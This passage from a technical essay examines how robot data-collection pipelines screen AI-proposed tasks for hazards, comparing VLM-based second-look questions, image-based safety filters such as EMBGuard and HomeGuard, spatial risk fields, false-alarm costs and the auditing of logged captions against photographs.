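Robot planners have used similar methods for some time. In *RePLan* (2024), a language model sends questions to a Perceiver component, and later prompts include both the questions and the answers. The planner in *GraphEQA* (2024) receives a text map of the scene and relevant images, and its prompt includes a warning that the map may be incomplete and an instruction to look for visual confirmation. Writing captions for a known question may also help. *QG-CoC* (2025) reports that such captions led to more accurate answers about sets of images than captions written without the question, and *Reasoning-Aligned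 Perception Decoupling for Scalable Multi-modal Reasoning* (2025) trains VLMs to write question-specific captions for a text-only reasoner.

The system should not leave it to the LLM to decide whether to ask. An LLM that has read only about a sponge, a mug and a cloth has no particular reason to worry about the cloth. A fixed set of questions for every task avoids this problem:

```
function second_look(task, photo):
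    moved = objects the task would move or touch
    path  = area the arm would cross

    questions = [
        "What is under, on or against {moved}?",
        "What else could the arm touch in {path}?",
        "Could any of it cut, burn, spill or break,
         or is any of it alive?"
    ]

    answer = ask_vlm(photo, task, questions)
             # verdict: "clear", "hazard" or "cannot tell"
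    save(photo, task, questions, answer)

    if answer.verdict == "clear":
        return ACCEPT
    return REJECT
```

The robot proceeds only if the VLM reports that the area is clear. "Hazard", "cannot tell" and a missing or garbled answer all lead to rejection. If the code rejected only on "hazard", the robot would proceed even when the VLM's answer was "cannot tell".

Under the strict version, a careful VLM might answer "cannot tell" for every cloth, because a photograph never shows what is completely under one, and the robot would never practice with cloths. The robot could sometimes find out by looking from another side before it touches anything. *ExploreVLM* (2025) builds this into planning, with an exploration stage that gathers missing information before the robot carries out the task.

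In the 200-hazard audit, a perfect second look would recover the 40 hazards the VLM recognized but did not name, because its questions resemble the direct question the VLM already answered correctly. It could also catch the 6 the proposer ignored. The pipeline would then handle 160 of the 200 hazards, up from 114.

The other 40 would still get through, because the second look sends the same photograph to the same VLM. These cases need a better VLM, a closer photograph or a safeguard that doesn't depend on recognition, such as clearing the counter beforehand, as AutoRT's staff did.

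In the earlier knife example, even if a second look found every knife the VLM can recognize, there would still be a slightly over 1% chance that a knife is present after a "clear" verdict. That is slightly too high if the harm is 100 times as bad as a lost attempt.

### Task filters that receive the image

When a text-only LLM asks the questions, it gets the answers in words, which can also omit things. An image-based task filter avoids this step because it receives the photograph along with the proposed task and judges whether the task is safe.

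In *EMBGUARD*, Choi, Kwon and colleagues (2026) trained two small VLMs, with 2 and 4 billion parameters, to do this. Given a scene image and an action, EMBGuard outputs whether the action is risky, which of seven types of risk it involves and what the hazard is. The training set has 15,100 pairs of actions and computer-generated images, many of which differ in only one respect. For example, watering a houseplant is risky if a power strip lies below it, but safe if the power strip is gone. Moving the power strip isn't risky either, so a model can't learn to judge risk just by checking whether a power strip is present.

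For the main test, the team photographed 329 real scenes, 179 paired with a risky action and 150 with a safe one.

| Judge | Correct judgments |
|---|---|
| People (on a sample of 40 scenes) | 85.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 55.8% |
| EMBGuard, 4 billion parameters | 54.3% |
| Answering "risky" every time | 54.4% |

EMBGuard is competitive with much larger commercial models, as the paper states, but none of them did much better than a program that always answers "risky". Gemini 2.5 Pro came close to doing this, flagging 83.3% of the safe actions. EMBGuard did better on held-out computer-generated images, with 71.2% correct, but those images resemble its training data.

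Even when a model correctly judged an action to be risky, it often named the wrong hazard. EMBGuard's larger version named the right one in 14.6% of such cases and GPT-5.1 in 33.4%. In one published example, a knife lay directly beneath a dish towel, and the model described the hazard as "There are plate and tongs."

A wrong explanation matters if the proposer uses it to choose a safer task. Choi and colleagues gave filter outputs to planning models and compared the models' next actions with fixes that people had written. The actions matched 90.4% of the time when both the type of risk and the hazard were right, 58.6% when only the hazard was wrong, and 28.4% when both were wrong. The paper also notes that EMBGuard can't detect a hazard outside the camera's view, that it judges actions described in text instead of the arm's movements, and that the team did not test it on a physical robot.

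Another filter, *HomeGuard*, has better results, partly because Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained it to look at the relevant objects. Built from Qwen3-VL, it first draws a box around the object that the task would involve and describes that object's condition. It then marks nearby objects that could make the task dangerous, and only then judges the risk. For "pick up the cloth," it would start with the cloth and then examine what was next to it.

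On a test with 512 unsafe scenes and 272 safe ones, the 8-billion-parameter version flagged 91.0% of the unsafe scenes and 13.1% of the safe ones, while Gemini 3 Pro flagged 87.5% and 25.2%. The boxes helped mainly by reducing false alarms. When the team trained the 4-billion-parameter version without rewards for accurate boxes, it caught about as many unsafe scenes but flagged 42.4% of safe ones, up from 22.0%. This fits the IS-Bench result that boxes around objects made models more aware of risks.

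HomeGuard's test images came from the same editing process as its training images, which probably improved its results. On two outside benchmarks, the larger version flagged 25.0% and 30.7% of the safe cases as unsafe. Using HomeGuard to guide a planning model on IS-Bench raised the share of tasks completed safely from 29.5% to 45.7%, so more than half still failed or broke a safety condition.

Giving a filter the image can also reduce false alarms. In *HazardArena*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) used Qwen3-VL-32B to judge whether instructions to a simulated robot were safe. With text alone, it caught 91.6% of the unsafe instructions and wrongly flagged 25.0% of the safe ones. With the image as well, it caught 83.3% and wrongly flagged 13.8%. The unsafe instructions named the hazard, such as putting a fork into a power strip, so the high text-only score does not show that a filter can do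 without the image. Even with the image, the judge missed every hazard to property and classed throwing away valuables as harmless.

These checks take about 0.7 seconds with EMBGuard's larger version, about 3 with the judge in HazardArena and roughly 10 with HomeGuard. The robot in FIND made an attempt about every 47 seconds, so a 10-second check before each attempt would add about a fifth to the time, while EMBGuard's would add very little.

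### The cost of false alarms

Suppose the 200 hazards are again spread across 4,000 scenes, with one task proposed per scene and 86 of those tasks unsafe. A filter that catches every hazard the VLM can recognize would prevent 46 of the unsafe tasks. It would also reject some tasks in the 3,800 scenes without hazards. The table applies three of the measured false-alarm rates to those scenes.

| False-alarm rate | Safe tasks rejected | Safe tasks rejected per unsafe task prevented |
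|---|---|---|
| 13.1% (HomeGuard, on its own test) | About 500 | 11 |
| 25.2% (Gemini 3 Pro, on the same test) | About 960 | 21 |
| 83.3% (Gemini 2.5 Pro, on EMBGuard's test) | About 3,170 | 69 |

Even the worst of these filters is worth using if disturbing a hazard is 100 times as bad as losing an attempt, but only the best one is worth using if it is 15 times as bad. The real rates could be lower, since the benchmarks' safe scenes often resemble unsafe ones and most kitchen counters are less confusing. But the table assumes that each filter catches every recognizable hazard, which none of them would.

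Rejecting one task usually does little harm, because the proposer can suggest another, but rejecting many tasks of the same kind makes the data less varied. If the filter rejects most tasks that involve cloths, kettles or anything near a stove, the robot will collect thousands of recordings of sponges and plastic bowls. The team should therefore track rejections by type of object as well as in total, and use the control photographs from the audit to find out which rejections were mistakes.

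### Turning hazards into spatial limits

Some tasks are dangerous only if the arm takes the wrong route. A robot can safely move a cup of coffee next to a laptop as long as it doesn't carry the cup over the keyboard. A filter that can only accept or reject tasks must either reject this one or risk a spill.

*Grounding Object-to-Object Hazard Reasoning into 3D Risk Fields for Task-Conditioned Safety* (Sosa Guzmán, Song and colleagues, 2026) lets the robot do a task under spatial constraints, rather than only accept or reject it. A VLM receives the task and an image of the scene, and first decides whether to reject the task outright, as it should for putting a metal cup in a microwave. Otherwise, it lists pairs of objects that could cause harm together and chooses from five spatial relations to avoid. In the coffee example, it outputs the cup, the laptop, a spill hazard and "avoid_above."

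The system then converts these words into a region of space. An image-segmentation model finds the laptop's pixels, and a depth camera gives their positions in three dimensions. For "avoid_above," the system extends those points upward into a pillar. It smooths the points into a density ρ and calculates, for any position x,

Γ(x) = 1 + ln(ρ_ref / ρ(x)) / κ,

where ρ_ref is the density at the surface of the region and κ controls how far its influence reaches. Γ is less than 1 inside the region, 1 at its surface and more than 1 outside. The controller calculates Γ at the center, the corners and the middle of each face of a box around the cup, and uses the lowest value to steer. This keeps the rim of the cup from passing over the laptop while its center stays clear.

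In six simulated tasks, the robot finished safely 81.4% of the time on average. When the VLM (here GPT-4o) received a written description of the scene instead of the image, the average fell to 34.5%, below the 45.6% it achieved with no information about the scene. The text version missed hazards and also often failed to name the object it was supposed to handle. Ordinary obstacle avoidance, which cannot recognize a spill, reached 51.7%.

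The image also prevented needless rejections, but only when combined with the fixed set of functions that the VLM used to report hazards. Every version rejected all 96 runs of tasks that no route could make safe. The table shows how many of the other 183 runs each version rejected by mistake.

| Input besides the task | Free-form answer | Fixed functions |
|---|---|---|
| Written scene description | 141 | 54 |
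| Image | 127 | 0 |

The image barely helped when answers were free-form. A team that adds the image to its filter and still gets many false alarms should therefore check the answer format before blaming the model's vision.

Spatial limits would help less with the knife under the cloth. The system builds each region from points the depth camera captures, which would include the handle but not the blade. The five relations don't cover a cloth that drags a knife with it, so the safest output would be to reject the task. The limits also depend on a single view captured before the robot moves, and if the VLM doesn't recognize the handle, there is no region to avoid.

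### Replacing the pipeline with an image-seeing proposer

The largest change is to have one multimodal model propose tasks from the photograph. This removes the failures that come from writing a caption, and it can produce better and safer ideas. The team has to rewrite its prompts, pay for a model that is good at both vision and reasoning, and repeat the audit, because the old pipeline's results no longer apply.

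The new proposer needs a check as much as the old one did, because it can still ignore a knife that it would report if asked. The same model can do the check, but it should do so in a separate request with the questions from the pseudocode, so that it has to examine the area around the cloth before giving a verdict.

Giving the proposer a caption along with the photograph can make its proposals worse. *Query-Dependent Use of Generated Descriptions for Reliable Visual Question Answering* (2026) tested four VLMs on pairs of questions about the same image, one about the whole scene and one about an object that covered less than 5% of it. Adding a caption to the prompt improved answers about the whole scene but worsened answers about the small objects, and it overturned many answers that the models had gotten right from the image alone. A knife handle is far below the 5% limit. A team that wants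 to use both should compare proposals from the photograph alone with proposals from both, and leave the caption out of the proposer's prompt if it makes the proposals worse.

### Reasons to keep a caption

A caption is still useful after the proposer starts receiving images. A supervisor can read a sentence much faster than they can study a photograph. A simple text rule can stop every task in a scene whose caption includes "knife," "stove" or "cat," using very little computation and giving the same result each time. With a text-only LLM, an engineer can also change one phrase in the logged caption and rerun the LLM to find out whether that phrase caused a bad proposal. Chen and colleagues keep a similar record for their safety judge, saving the task, the decision, a risk score and a short reason each time.

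A proposer that sees the image can also write a caption for the log, but unlike in a caption-first pipeline, the model may have based the task on something in the photograph that the caption leaves out.

Even a complete log can hide an omission. The record for the kitchen might read as follows:

- **Caption:** "A kitchen counter with a sponge, a white mug and a gray cloth."
- **Task:** "Pick up the cloth."
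- **Filter:** "Accepted. The task involves no sharp, hot or living things."

Every line is reasonable given the one before it, and the caption contains no false statement. A reviewer who reads only the log would approve the task, because they have the same information as the LLM. A more detailed caption could make this worse, since a paragraph about the cloth's texture and the mug's color suggests that the VLM examined the whole counter.

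The log therefore has to include the photograph and any questions and answers from the second look. Someone also has to compare a random sample of accepted tasks, including those that look harmless, with the photographs. In the earlier knife example, about 2% of the captions that don't mention a knife describe a scene with a visible one. A reviewer who compared 100 of those captions with their photographs would have about a 12% chance of finding no omitted knives, and one who compared 300 would have about a 0.2% chance.
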